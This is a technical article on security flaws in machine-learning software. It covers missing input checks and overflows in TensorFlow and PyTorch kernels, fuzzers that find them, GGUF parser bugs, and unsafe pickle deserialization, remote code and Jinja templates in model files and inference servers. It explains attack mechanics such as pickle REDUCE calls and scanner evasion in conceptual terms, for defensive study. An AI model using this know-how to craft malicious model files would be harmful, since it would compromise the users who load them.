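One repair is to store the count in 64 bits. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues describe a TensorFlow flaw in which a developer had stored an element count in a 32-bit variable, and the suggested fix was to use a 64-bit one. With that change, the kernel above would request the full 17.2 billion bytes, and the request would either succeed or fail with an error. But 64-bit products can overflow too if a tensor has several large dimensions, so it is safer to check before multiplying. After confirming that both dimensions are positive, the kernel can reject the shape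 if `rows > limit / cols`, where `limit` is the largest count the programmer allows.

### Wrong conditions and ignored failures

Sometimes a check exists but has the wrong condition. TensorFlow's `QuantizeAndDequantizeV2` operation, which rounds numbers to a coarser scale and converts them back, takes an `axis` argument that selects a dimension of the input. The check accepted an axis if it was −1, a permitted special case, or less than the number of dimensions, so every number below −1 also passed. The kernel then used the negative number to calculate a position in memory, which fell before the start of its buffer. According to Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, an attacker could use this to read or write data on the heap. The developers fixed it by also requiring the axis to be at least −1.

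Even a correct check can't prevent an error if the program skips it. TensorFlow checks some dimensions during shape inference, but its guide to secure use explains that eager mode skips the shape-inference functions and any checks in them. Eager mode runs each operation immediately and is the default in version 2. The maintainers expect this to have little effect on security, because an attacker would need to control the model, and they advise against serving models in eager mode. Still, programmers should put a check in the kernel if they want it to run every time.

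A null-pointer error can come from failing to check a result instead of an input. llama.cpp reads models from GGUF files, which hold the model's weights and descriptive fields such as names. To read a name, the parser has to reserve memory for the text, and this can fail if the file is corrupt, for example if it gives an absurd length. Wang and colleagues trace the flaw CVE-2024-41130 to the function `gguf_fread_str`, which could fail to reserve this memory and leave a null pointer that the program then used as if it pointed to text.

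Operating systems normally keep the addresses around zero unused, so using a null pointer crashes the program at once. One such flaw, CVE-2024-41130, affected versions of llama.cpp before b3427, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-41130*. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies it as CWE-476 and lists a score of 5.4, "Medium", in its own *CVE-2024-41130* (2024). Wang and colleagues classify it as memory corruption, but their description supports only a crash.

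### Root causes and repairs

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues recorded a type, a root cause and a repair for each of the 683 flaws they studied. The most common root cause was "data type", with 215 flaws (31.4%), followed by memory management (30.4%), faulty program logic (13.9%), misuse of programming interfaces (10.3%) and concurrency (4.3%). The causes of the other 64 were unclear.

The largest subtype of "data type" flaws is a missing check on a property of a tensor or array, such as its shape. This accounts for 73 flaws, 42 of them in TensorFlow. Another 49 come from unsuitable data types, 44 from integers with the wrong range and 29 from missing overflow checks. Unchecked tensor properties caused about 11% of all the flaws, compared with 31.4% for the whole "data type" group. Including missing overflow checks raises the 11% to 15%.

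The most common repair was to add a check, which developers did for 155 flaws (22.6%). Of these checks, 78 were on tensor or array properties, 39 were for overflow and 38 were for null pointers. Developers fixed another 130 flaws by correcting how the code released or initialized memory, 115 by changing the program's logic and 101 by changing data types.

The right repair depends a lot on the library. In TensorFlow, developers added a check for 78 of 250 flaws and corrected memory handling for only 7. In NumPy, they added a check for 30 of 149 flaws and corrected memory handling for 58, mostly because NumPy had many memory leaks. A campaign to add input checks would have helped TensorFlow much more than NumPy.

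### Finding missing checks

Fuzzing means running a program many times on unusual or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Random bytes work well against a program that reads image files, but they are a poor way to test a tensor library because most don't form valid arguments. Python functions usually don't declare which types they expect, so a fuzzer that calls them has to guess the types or needs a person's help.

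Christou and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with the C++ kernels, which do declare their types. Their tool, IvySyn, runs the library's tests until they reach a kernel, then calls the kernel repeatedly with different arguments of the right types, including tensors with random dimensions, extreme values or no elements. When a kernel crashes, IvySyn tries to write a short program that passes the same input through the library's Python API, to show that a caller can reach the flaw.

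IvySyn tested 1,159 kernels in TensorFlow and PyTorch and found crashes in 184. For 135 of them, it produced a Python program that triggers the crash. Most of the other PyTorch crashes were in kernels with no Python binding. Developers fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, of which 39 received CVE numbers. Tensors with random dimensions led to 46 of the 135 programs, more than any other kind of input.

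The type information seems to help find crashes. On a set of 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found 80 crashes over five runs. Atheris, a fuzzer from Google, found 47 when it chose the types itself and 64 when it used IvySyn's types.

Some flaws appear only when two arguments are inconsistent. For example, TensorFlow's `SparseTensorDenseAdd` takes a list of values and a list of their positions, and the two lists must be the same length. In *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues built a fuzzer called Orion to search for such combinations. They studied 376 past flaws, 278 from TensorFlow's CVE records and 98 from PyTorch's issue tracker, and turned the inputs that had caused them into rules. One rule, which gives an operation tensors whose shapes don't match, covers 85 of the 376.

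Orion reported 135 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow 2.13.0 and PyTorch 1.13.1. Developers confirmed 76, including 69 they hadn't known about, and the other 59 were awaiting a response. The past flaws Orion used as examples came from older versions, so it was not just rediscovering them. For PyTorch, though, those versions ran up to 1.13.0, only one small release before the version tested. The results therefore support the claim that programmers repeat a mistake elsewhere in the same code more strongly than the claim that old rules keep working as a library changes.

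Static analysers, which examine code without running it, did far worse. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues ran five of them on 410 known flaws in TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and mlpack. The tools detected five flaws according to the paper's abstract and four according to its main text, so they missed about 99% either way. The abstract gives five out of 410 as 0.01%, but the correct figure is 1.2%. The paper cites an earlier test on 27 general software projects in which such tools found between 20% and 53% of the flaws.

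Even that low figure includes some luck. The tool Flawfinder gets credit for detecting a TensorFlow flaw in which a thread had too little stack memory, but its warning was about TensorFlow's `StrCat` function, which has the same name as a different string function that Microsoft has banned as unsafe. `StrCat` happened to be on the line where the developer increased the stack size.

Flawfinder and RATS, another of the five, search for the names of risky functions, but a missing check has no name to search for. To detect one, a tool has to determine that a tensor's shape can come from outside, follow the shape through the code and establish that nothing tests it. The paper includes a TensorFlow function in which the programmer wrote the comment "assumes rank >= 2" directly above the line that needed a tensor with at least two dimensions. The assumption was wrong, which caused a heap buffer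 overflow.

Nobody has run all of these tools on the same flaws, so the fuzzers' large apparent advantage here doesn't come from a direct comparison. IvySyn and Orion found an unknown share of the existing flaws, while the analysers had to find particular ones. The analysers' results also come from versions released before language models became common in code analysis.

### New findings in inference engines

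In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to inference engines, the programs that run trained language models and answer requests. The GGUF parser in llama.cpp had more problems than the null pointer of 2024. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), which a researcher posted to a public mailing list in May, covers several flaws, including out-of-bounds reads, in the C++ parser and the Python reader for the same format.

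*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, August 2026) describes ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. Some work like the example with 65,536 rows. A GGUF file begins with the sizes and types of its tensors, and if the program uses these values without checking them against the file's actual length, a count can wrap around or a read can run past the end of the data. Five of the ten vulnerabilities were still unpatched when the researchers checked on 1 June. Tokarev and Itach had been unable to complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, and they published their own patches.

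The most severe of the ten are a different kind of error, called use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. llama.cpp's server can be set to unload the model after a period without requests, which frees memory. If a request arrives at the wrong moment, one part of the program can release the model while another is still using it. Checking the request wouldn't prevent this, because the request may be valid. The developers have to make sure the program can't release the model until every request using it has finished.

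*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested a GGUF parser with malformed files, some made by changing fields expected to cause trouble and others generated with the fuzzer AFL++. The parser rejected all of them, and the paper reports no crashes or memory corruption, though it cautions that such a test covers only some of the possible files. This is a reason to think that the easy mistakes are becoming rarer. It doesn't contradict the earlier reports, since fuzzers miss flaws and developers had already fixed some of the flaws in those reports.

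Valid requests alone can trigger some flaws in serving software. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that changes the timing and combination of valid requests rather than the bytes of a single request. In tests on vLLM and SGLang, two engines that serve many users at once, GRIEF found 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed 10 of them, including two with CVE numbers.

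Seven of the confirmed flaws let one user's request affect the contents of another's. These engines cache intermediate results to avoid repeating work. In one case, a request picked up another user's stale results, so the model gave an answer copied from the wrong conversation. In another, a valid but unusual request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first word, then stopped their requests altogether. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes would have missed both problems.

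AI systems now do more of the searching for vulnerabilities. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that find and reproduce them, while *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) uses small decision models to find memory-safety flaws at scale on ordinary graphics cards. Fixing the flaws may then become harder than finding them. According to llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, the project's volunteer maintainers ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw, refuse reports written exclusively by AI, and require a working demonstration with every report. A fuzzer can supply that demonstration, but a list of suspicious lines is not enough.

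### Is a crash a vulnerability if only a local caller can cause it?

Most of the crashes that IvySyn found seem to have been able to stop a program but not corrupt its memory. Of the 135 that a Python program could trigger, 56 were deliberate aborts, 20 were arithmetic errors such as division by zero, and 59 were segmentation faults, where the operating system stops a program for using memory it shouldn't. Christou and colleagues examined 55 of the segmentation faults with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports the cause of memory errors. They found that 28 were null-pointer errors and 27 were reads or writes that an attacker might be able to use to steal or alter data. The aborts, arithmetic errors and null-pointer errors, which don't corrupt memory, therefore account for at least 104 of the 135 crashes (77%).

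The aborts are an exception because they happen when a check works. TensorFlow has internal checks that end the whole program if a condition fails. This prevents a bad memory access, but returning an error message to the caller would also prevent it, without the crash. Of the 39 CVE numbers from this research, 22 were for aborts.

The argument against calling these vulnerabilities is that the caller gains nothing. A person who can choose any TensorFlow operation and its arguments is already running code in that process, and could end the program with a single ordinary command. TensorFlow's maintainers apply the same reasoning to models, which they regard as programs. They count memory corruption as a security issue only if somebody can exploit it through "production-grade, benign models", and they don't count it as a vulnerability when one model exhausts a server's resources and brings it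 down. PyTorch's *Security Policy* likewise equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

Christou and colleagues argue for counting memory errors as vulnerabilities, because the person who supplies the input may not be the person who wrote the program. They give the example of IBM's Watson Discovery, which uses TensorFlow internally. IBM treated memory errors in TensorFlow as vulnerabilities in its own service, reasoning that an attacker could trigger them with a specially crafted request. TensorFlow's developers can't inspect every such service, so they can't rule out that an outsider could reach a flaw.

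TensorFlow's practice used to be closer to this view. GitLab's *TensorFlow has segfault in array_ops.upper_bound* lists older advisories, including one for an operation that aborted if its size argument had the wrong shape. The developers said they would fix it in version 2.11 and in three older release lines. The current policy requires anyone reporting memory corruption to demonstrate an exploit against one of Alphabet's published models.

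The most useful distinction is probably which of the operation's arguments causes the crash. An outsider can often influence the size or content of the data, by uploading a strange image, for instance, but rarely gets to choose the operation or its `axis`. The local-caller argument is therefore strong when a crash needs a strange `axis`, but fails when a strange image is enough. TensorFlow's policy accounts for this with a test of whether an ordinary model exposes the flaw. However, Alphabet's models are only a sample, so a company whose own model uses a rarer operation could be exposed to a flaw that nobody can demonstrate on the published ones.

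llama.cpp's policy goes further by excluding all denial-of-service bugs in its server, even if a stranger on the network can cause them. The local-caller argument doesn't justify that. It makes more sense as a decision about how volunteers should spend their time. The policy is also hard to apply to model files. It covers the directory that contains the GGUF parser, but it excludes the dangers of untrusted models, and a malicious GGUF file would seem to fall under both rules.

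Other organisations don't have to accept a project's definition of a vulnerability. The llama.cpp maintainers tell users not to expose its RPC backend, which spreads a model over several computers, to an untrusted network. Red Hat (2026) still gave "urgent" priority to CVE-2026-34159, in which the backend skipped all its bounds checks whenever a tensor's buffer field was zero. The security company Corgea lists CVE-2025-2953, a PyTorch crash that requires local access, with a low score of 3.3. That flaw has a CVE number even though the entry links to PyTorch's policy on untrusted models.

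The policies are clearer about flaws in features they describe as safe. PyTorch's developers wrote that loading a model file with `weights_only=True` was secure as far as they knew. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) recorded that a crafted file could corrupt memory even with that setting. This is a vulnerability regardless of how one treats local callers, and the advisory gave it a severity score of 8.8.

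These choices greatly affect the counts. When the Orion researchers collected their data, TensorFlow had 407 published security reports and PyTorch had four CVE records. Differences in how the projects reported flaws probably explain this hundredfold gap better than differences in code quality, since the two libraries do similar work and IvySyn found 103 crashing kernels in one and 81 in the other.

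### What memory-safe languages would remove

Memory-safe languages such as Python keep reads and writes inside a buffer automatically, but Python is too slow for most kernels. Rust is the usual candidate to replace C++ because it is memory-safe and can be about as fast. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies counted the code in 172 important open-source projects and found that memory-unsafe languages made up 64% of TensorFlow, 50% of PyTorch, 42% of NumPy and 6% of pandas.

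If a programmer translated the kernel with 65,536 rows into ordinary Rust, the multiplication could still wrap around and make the buffer too small, because Rust's optimized builds don't check for overflow by default. But when the loop reached the last element of the first row, which is outside the buffer, Rust's bounds check would stop the program, so the missing check would cause a crash but not memory corruption.

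The flaw types that Shiri Harzevili and colleagues recorded give a rough estimate of how much safe Rust would help. It prevents the invalid memory access behind buffer errors, null-pointer errors, use-after-free and uninitialized resources, which together make up 30% of the flaws, though some of these would become crashes instead. Memory leaks, infinite loops and numeric errors make up another 54%, and Rust would not prevent most of them. The remaining 16% are concurrency errors, some of which Rust prevents, and miscellaneous flaws. The 30% matters most to an attacker who wants to steal data or take control, so Rust would do less for an operator worried about crashes.

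Programs in memory-safe languages also depend on unsafe code. The agencies examined three projects written mainly in such languages, and all three relied on components written in unsafe ones. Ansible had no unsafe code of its own, but its dependencies contained about 19,000 lines of it. Rust programmers can also switch off some of the language's protections in marked blocks, often for good reasons. The fuzzer in *deepSURF* (2025), which uses a language model to help write its test programs, found 26 memory-corruption vulnerabilities in 27 Rust packages, six of them previously unknown.

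A memory-safe language would also not have prevented the mixed-up conversations that Zhao and colleagues found, because an engine can read a cache entry that is within bounds but belongs to another user.

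## Why can loading a model run someone else's code?

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers, and the program that loads the file runs those instructions. They can be in the weights file, in Python files that come with it, or in a template for formatting conversations. Whoever made the file can do anything on the computer that the person loading it could do, such as reading passwords or installing another program. A memory-safe language doesn't prevent this, because the loader stays within its own memory and works as its designers intended.

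### Pickle files are small programs

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loader carries them out one at a time. The loader keeps its working values on a stack, adding and removing them only at the top.

Most of the instructions simply build data. One puts a number on the stack, another creates an empty dictionary, and `SETITEM` takes a key and a value off the stack and stores them in the dictionary underneath. But a file can also make the loader call a function. The file below makes it call Python's `len`, which counts the characters in a piece of text, on the word "model".

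| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL builtins len` | Finds the function `len` in Python's `builtins` module | `len` |
| `MARK` | Adds a marker | `len`, marker |
| `UNICODE model` | Adds the text "model" | `len`, marker, "model" |
| `TUPLE` | Gathers everything above the marker into one list of arguments | `len`, ("model") |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the function with those arguments and keeps the result | 5 |
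| `STOP` | Returns the top value to the program | Empty |

The program that loaded the file receives the number 5, although the file doesn't contain a 5. Calling `len` is harmless, but its name came from the file, and an ordinary loader will look up almost any function that Python can import. Some of these functions run text as code or start other programs. Pickle has no loops or conditions, but an attacker can use one call to start a program that has both.

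Checking that the loaded object is a tensor doesn't help, because the function call happens during loading, before there is an object to check. This weakness is called unsafe deserialization (CWE-502). To fix it, programmers have to restrict which functions the loader can call or stop loading pickle files from people they don't trust.

### Why so many model files used pickle

The pickle format allows function calls because Python can't know how to rebuild every object a programmer might invent. A class can define a method, `__reduce__`, that names a function and the arguments that will recreate the object. PyTorch relies on this to rebuild each tensor in a saved file, calling one of its own functions with the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers. A loader that blocked all function calls couldn't read these files.

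Pickle was also convenient. To resume a training run later, a researcher needs to save the weights along with other information, such as the settings, the number of steps completed and the internal state of the training algorithm. Pickle can save nearly all of this with one command, and PyTorch built its `torch.save` and `torch.load` functions on it. This was reasonable while researchers mostly loaded files they had made themselves, but it became a problem when they started downloading files made by other people.

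Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, hosted about 2.1 million of them in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Attackers upload malicious models to it. The paper cites earlier research in which a scanner called MalHug found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Some pickled models gave the attacker remote control of the computer or stole login details.

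Other formats that mix data with code can have the same problem. Siddiq and colleagues cite Keras, whose "Lambda" layers let a saved model include Python code (CVE-2024-3660). Wang and colleagues attribute 54 of the 529 flaws they counted to mishandled model files, prompt templates and datasets.

### Custom code shipped with a model

Running a model requires both its weights file and a program that uses the numbers in it. For a standard design, the `transformers` library already contains that program, and a configuration file supplies details such as the number of layers. A new design may need code that the library doesn't have, so its developers upload Python files alongside the weights.

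The library runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. It then downloads and imports them, and importing a Python file runs its code with all the permissions of the user's own programs. DeepSeek-R1, a popular open model from 2025, came with a custom configuration file of this kind. PyTorch Hub, an older collection of models, has a similar setting called `trust_repo`.

The setting is meant to run the author's code, so this is not a coding error, but users may not know what they have agreed to. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 developer discussions about the two settings and found that many people thought `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which means asking for one exact version of the files.

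If a user reads the code, finds it harmless and pins that version, the program will keep using it even if an attacker later takes over the author's account and replaces the code. Pinning doesn't protect a user who chose a malicious version without reading it.

### Chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as one piece of text, with markers showing where each person's turn begins. These markers vary by model, so developers usually supply a template that turns a list of messages into the right text. Most templates are written in Jinja, a language designed for building web pages in Python. Jinja has loops and conditions, and it can read the properties of Python objects. Without restrictions, a template can use those properties to get from an ordinary value to a function that runs commands.

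A file that looks like plain data can contain a template. LiteLLM, a program that gives developers one interface to many models, read templates from `tokenizer_config.json`. JSON is a text format for data and can't call functions, but LiteLLM passed the template in this file to Jinja without adequate protection, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-2952 Detail*. An attacker could run code by supplying a crafted configuration file.

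Developers have repeated this mistake. The Hacker News (2026) compares CVE-2026-5760, a flaw in the inference engine SGLang, with a 2024 flaw in `llama_cpp_python`, and notes that vLLM fixed a less severe flaw in the same area in late 2025. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, traced the SGLang flaw to a function that set up Jinja without its sandbox mode, which blocks dangerous operations. The template ran when a request reached the server's reranking feature, so a malicious model could load normally and do nothing until then.

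CERT/CC recommended Jinja's `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, which stops templates from reaching dangerous properties or changing the objects they receive. SGLang's developers had not responded when CERT/CC published, but they seem to have fixed the flaw since, because Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected. But a sandbox can have its own flaws, and a template with enough nested loops may keep a server busy without doing anything forbidden.

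The template can also come from outside a model file. GCVE's *GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h* (2025) describes a flaw in spacy-llm, a library for using language models in text analysis, that let an attacker run code by putting crafted text into the template field. The developers fixed it in version 0.7.3. The advisory lists the flaw under CWE-94, for code injection, and CWE-1336, which is specific to template engines.

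Shifat and colleagues use this advisory to illustrate how an attack could travel through prompts and model-generated text, but the advisory mentions only the template field. The difference matters because Jinja treats a value inserted into a fixed template as ordinary text, even if it looks like Jinja code. An attacker gains control when the program uses the attacker's text as the template. A programmer can therefore prevent most of these flaws by keeping templates fixed and passing everything else in as values.

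### Pickle between machines

Large models often run on several processors or computers, and the processes have to exchange data constantly. Pickle is convenient for this because a programmer can send any Python object without designing a message format. This is more dangerous than using pickle for model files, because an attacker who can connect to the right port doesn't have to persuade anyone to download anything.

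In an early version of vLLM, the `MessageQueue.dequeue()` function passed data from the network straight to the pickle loader, according to OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025), which gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes an investigation that began with Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and called `recv_pyobj()`, a function that receives a message and unpickles it. The connection had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could send a message. The researchers then found nearly the same code in other inference engines. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed code from both.

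The developers repaired it in different ways:

| Software | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Replaced the vulnerable engine with a newer one by default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Kept pickle but added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |

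NVIDIA's check is an HMAC, a value that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the values differ. This blocks messages from anyone without the key, provided the receiver checks the HMAC before unpickling. But an attacker who takes over one machine in the group gets the key and can still run code on the others. JSON and msgpack avoid this risk because neither format has an instruction for calling a function.

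Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, but could identify only some of them as belonging to inference servers. Many other programs use ZeroMQ, and most of them may never unpickle anything, so the total is not a count of vulnerable inference engines.

SGLang shows how hard it is to remove pickle one call at a time. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two places where the engine unpickled unauthenticated network messages, plus a script that unpickled crash reports. Version 0.5.10 fixed these. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described two more deserialization flaws, one of which involved `dill`, an extension of pickle. A sixth flaw followed in July, in the part of the engine that keeps backups for models split across machines. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle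 deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), the developers had begun moving to msgpack, but pickle was still on by default.

These were six flaws in one project in about four months, all from the same design decision. A count of advisories includes each as a separate case of unsafe deserialization, along with every project that copied the code. The count is a fair measure of how many repairs people had to make, but a weaker measure of how often programmers independently make the mistake.

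Replacing pickle wouldn't have solved the security problem in Ray, a framework for spreading Python work over many computers. Ray is designed to send pickled functions to other machines to run, and its job interface accepts whole programs. Attackers in the ShadowRay campaign, which Oligo linked to cryptocurrency mining, used that interface, which didn't require a password. Ray's developers disputed that this was a vulnerability (CVE-2023-48022) because their documentation told users to keep Ray on a trusted network. The useful fixes are authentication and a closed port, because an outsider who can submit a program openly doesn't need to hide one in a pickle.

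### How much shared model code is risky?

Siddiq and colleagues tried to measure how much custom code people share and what flaws it has. They collected the file lists of every model repository on five sites and found 46,097 repositories with a tag or file name that indicated custom code. These repositories contained 128,487 Python files, but many of them never run when a user loads the model. The researchers therefore traced function calls from the files that the loader imports, which left 67,009 files.

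They ran three scanners for coding flaws (Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL) and one for known signs of malware (YARA). The percentages in the last four columns are shares of the repositories with custom code.

| Site | All repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
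| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | None | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | None | 11.53% |

Semgrep's 4.60% for Hugging Face is 1,691 of the 36,697 repositories with custom code, or about 0.08% of everything on the site. The 38.46% for PyTorch Hub is 10 repositories out of 26, so one repository moves the figure by almost four percentage points. The scanners also disagree a lot. Bandit flagged nearly a third of the OpenCSG repositories, while CodeQL flagged one in 200.

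Many of the findings have little to do with security. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which programmers use to check assumptions while testing. Semgrep's most common rule, which produced 1,946 of its roughly 4,600 findings, flags NumPy code inside PyTorch models. That rule is mainly about speed and exporting the model, and the paper's totals imply that its findings have no CWE number. Unsafe deserialization makes up 65% of Semgrep's findings with a CWE number, but only about 38% of all its findings.

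Some of the other alerts are probably false positives. Bandit reported 10,097 hard-coded passwords on Hugging Face, but it flags text assigned to variables with suspicious names, such as "token". A token is often a secret in web software but usually a piece of text in language-model code, so Bandit can flag a line that defines a padding token as a leaked password. The same ambiguity might explain why 98% of CodeQL's alerts on the site concern unsafe comparisons of secrets, since code that loads a model rarely compares secrets.

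YARA's results are even weaker evidence of danger. On Hugging Face, 83% of its matches were for a file format used in 3D design. Others were for names of virtual machines, which malware sometimes looks for to avoid being studied. Siddiq and colleagues call these matches malicious code in their conclusion, but in their results section they more cautiously treat them as signs of particular files or settings, which is the better-supported reading.

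The paper cites earlier work in which 91% of Bandit's findings were correct, but it doesn't report checking the new findings by hand. Even a correct finding may be of no use to an attacker. Suppose a model's code calls `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The model's author gains nothing from the call, because the user has already agreed to run whatever the author wrote. The call matters if somebody else controls the text, for instance if part of a user's prompt reaches `eval` on a company's server. A scanner that only detects the call can't distinguish between these situations.

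A clean scan doesn't prove that code is safe either. The scanners mostly look for careless code, so they can miss malicious code that is carefully written. Python programs can also choose which files to import while running, so the researchers' tracing may have missed some code, and they treat their figures as lower bounds. The study also left out repositories without custom code, although these can still contain malicious pickle files.

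The five sites do little to stop malicious code. As of October 2025, only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions before accepting them, which is feasible because it has only 16 repositories. None of the sites ran custom code in a sandbox.

### Restricted loading

PyTorch's main defence is the `weights_only=True setting` for `torch.load`, added in version 1.13. With this setting, `torch.load` still reads pickle files but accepts only a short list of functions and types, mostly the ones needed to rebuild tensors and simple containers. If a file refers to anything else, such as `len` in the earlier example, loading stops with an error.

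In April 2025, the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a crafted file could run commands anyway. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* confirms that the flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier and that version 2.6.0 fixed it. The advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, notes that people were using the setting specifically to protect themselves. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3.

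Zhou also found CVE-2026-24747, a memory-corruption flaw that PyTorch disclosed in January 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) attributes the flaw to two missing checks. The restricted loader didn't check that `SETITEM` was being applied to a dictionary, or that the declared number of elements matched the data in the file. The developers fixed both problems in version 2.10.0. Three days after disclosure, CISA had recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026).

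A program can also misuse a tensor after the restricted loader has accepted it. vLLM lets clients send a prompt as a tensor of numbers instead of text. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) explains that the server loaded the tensor with `weights_only=True`, confirmed that its numbers had the right type, and then converted it from sparse to ordinary form. A sparse tensor includes a list of positions, and PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped checking by default that these were inside the tensor. An invalid position made the conversion write outside its buffer, which could crash the server and might have let an attacker run code.

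Shifat and colleagues use that advisory as their example of CWE-502. The advisory does list CWE-502, but it also lists CWE-20 (improper input validation) and CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), which describe the flaw better. Checking the positions would have prevented it, but forbidding function calls wouldn't have. The first fix didn't add that check. According to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), it only turned the feature off by default, so an attacker could still crash the server of anyone who turned it back on.

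Restricted loading is still a large improvement. An ordinary pickle loader lets any file call any function, while an attacker has to find a flaw in the restricted loader to get past it. The main practical weakness may be that some legitimate files need functions outside the allowed list. A user who gets an error can approve the function, but can also turn off the restriction by setting `weights_only=False`. Siddiq and colleagues mention PickleBall, a research tool that tries to reduce this problem by allowing more kinds of legitimate pickle file while checking which operations they contain.

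### File scanners

Hugging Face scans files when users upload them. One of its tools, PickleScan, reads a pickle's instructions without carrying them out and looks for the names of dangerous functions. This catches simple attacks with little effort, but its list is never complete, because Python programs can import thousands of libraries and any of them might contain a function that indirectly runs code. An allowlist like PyTorch's instead rejects whatever its developers didn't think of.

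The scan also happens after the upload, so someone can download a malicious file before the result appears. Siddiq and colleagues cite work by the security company JFrog on other ways to evade scanners, including code that waits before acting or rewrites itself. These tools examine saved model files but not the Python code beside them. When Siddiq's team ran PickleScan and three similar tools on the repositories in their study, they found nothing in the code that runs when a model is loaded.

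### Data-only formats

A format with no instructions avoids the problem at its source. Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 for this purpose. A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. A file with one tensor of two rows and three columns could have this header:

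```
{"weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]}}
```

`F32` means each number takes four bytes, so the tensor needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes, which matches the offsets. The loader can check this arithmetic for every tensor before it reads any numbers. It can also use the numbers from the file without copying them, which makes loading fast. Nothing in the file names a function, so a correct loader never has to look one up.

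Data-only formats still need a correct loader, because their parsers can have memory errors, as llama.cpp's GGUF parser did. Anyone converting an old pickle file to safetensors has to open it first, and should do so with restricted loading or on an isolated machine. Siddiq and colleagues put adoption at only 6.6% of models, though that figure gives an abandoned upload the same weight as a model used by millions of people.

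Safetensors also stores only the tensors. The chat template is in a separate configuration file, and a new model design may still need custom code. DeepSeek-R1's developers released its weights in safetensors, but the example in Siddiq's paper still loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`.

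## Why does the tooling around models have the flaws of web applications?

Most tools built around models are web applications. An experiment tracker such as MLflow records training runs and displays them in a browser. A chat front end gives people a page for talking to a model, a workflow builder lets them connect prompts, models and data sources on screen, and a model server answers requests from other programs. All of these take requests over a network and return data from files, databases or a model, so they can have the same flaws as an online shop. But many of them began as tools for one person at one computer, who had no reason to attack the program.

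### From one computer to the network

A browser page is a convenient interface even for a program with a single user. The program starts a small web server, and the user opens it at `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself. Other computers can't connect, so a login page would only inconvenience the user.

The program becomes a network service when somebody changes the address it listens on. A server listening on `127.0.0.1` accepts connections only from its own computer, while one listening on `0.0.0.0` accepts them from any network the computer is on. People make this change for ordinary reasons, such as sharing the tool with colleagues or using a powerful machine in another room. The code stays the same, but file names and web addresses that used to come from the owner can now come from strangers.

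According to The Hacker News (2026), Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, listens only on `localhost` by default, but one setting exposes it to the internet. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, instead describe it as public by default. They also report that it requires no password.

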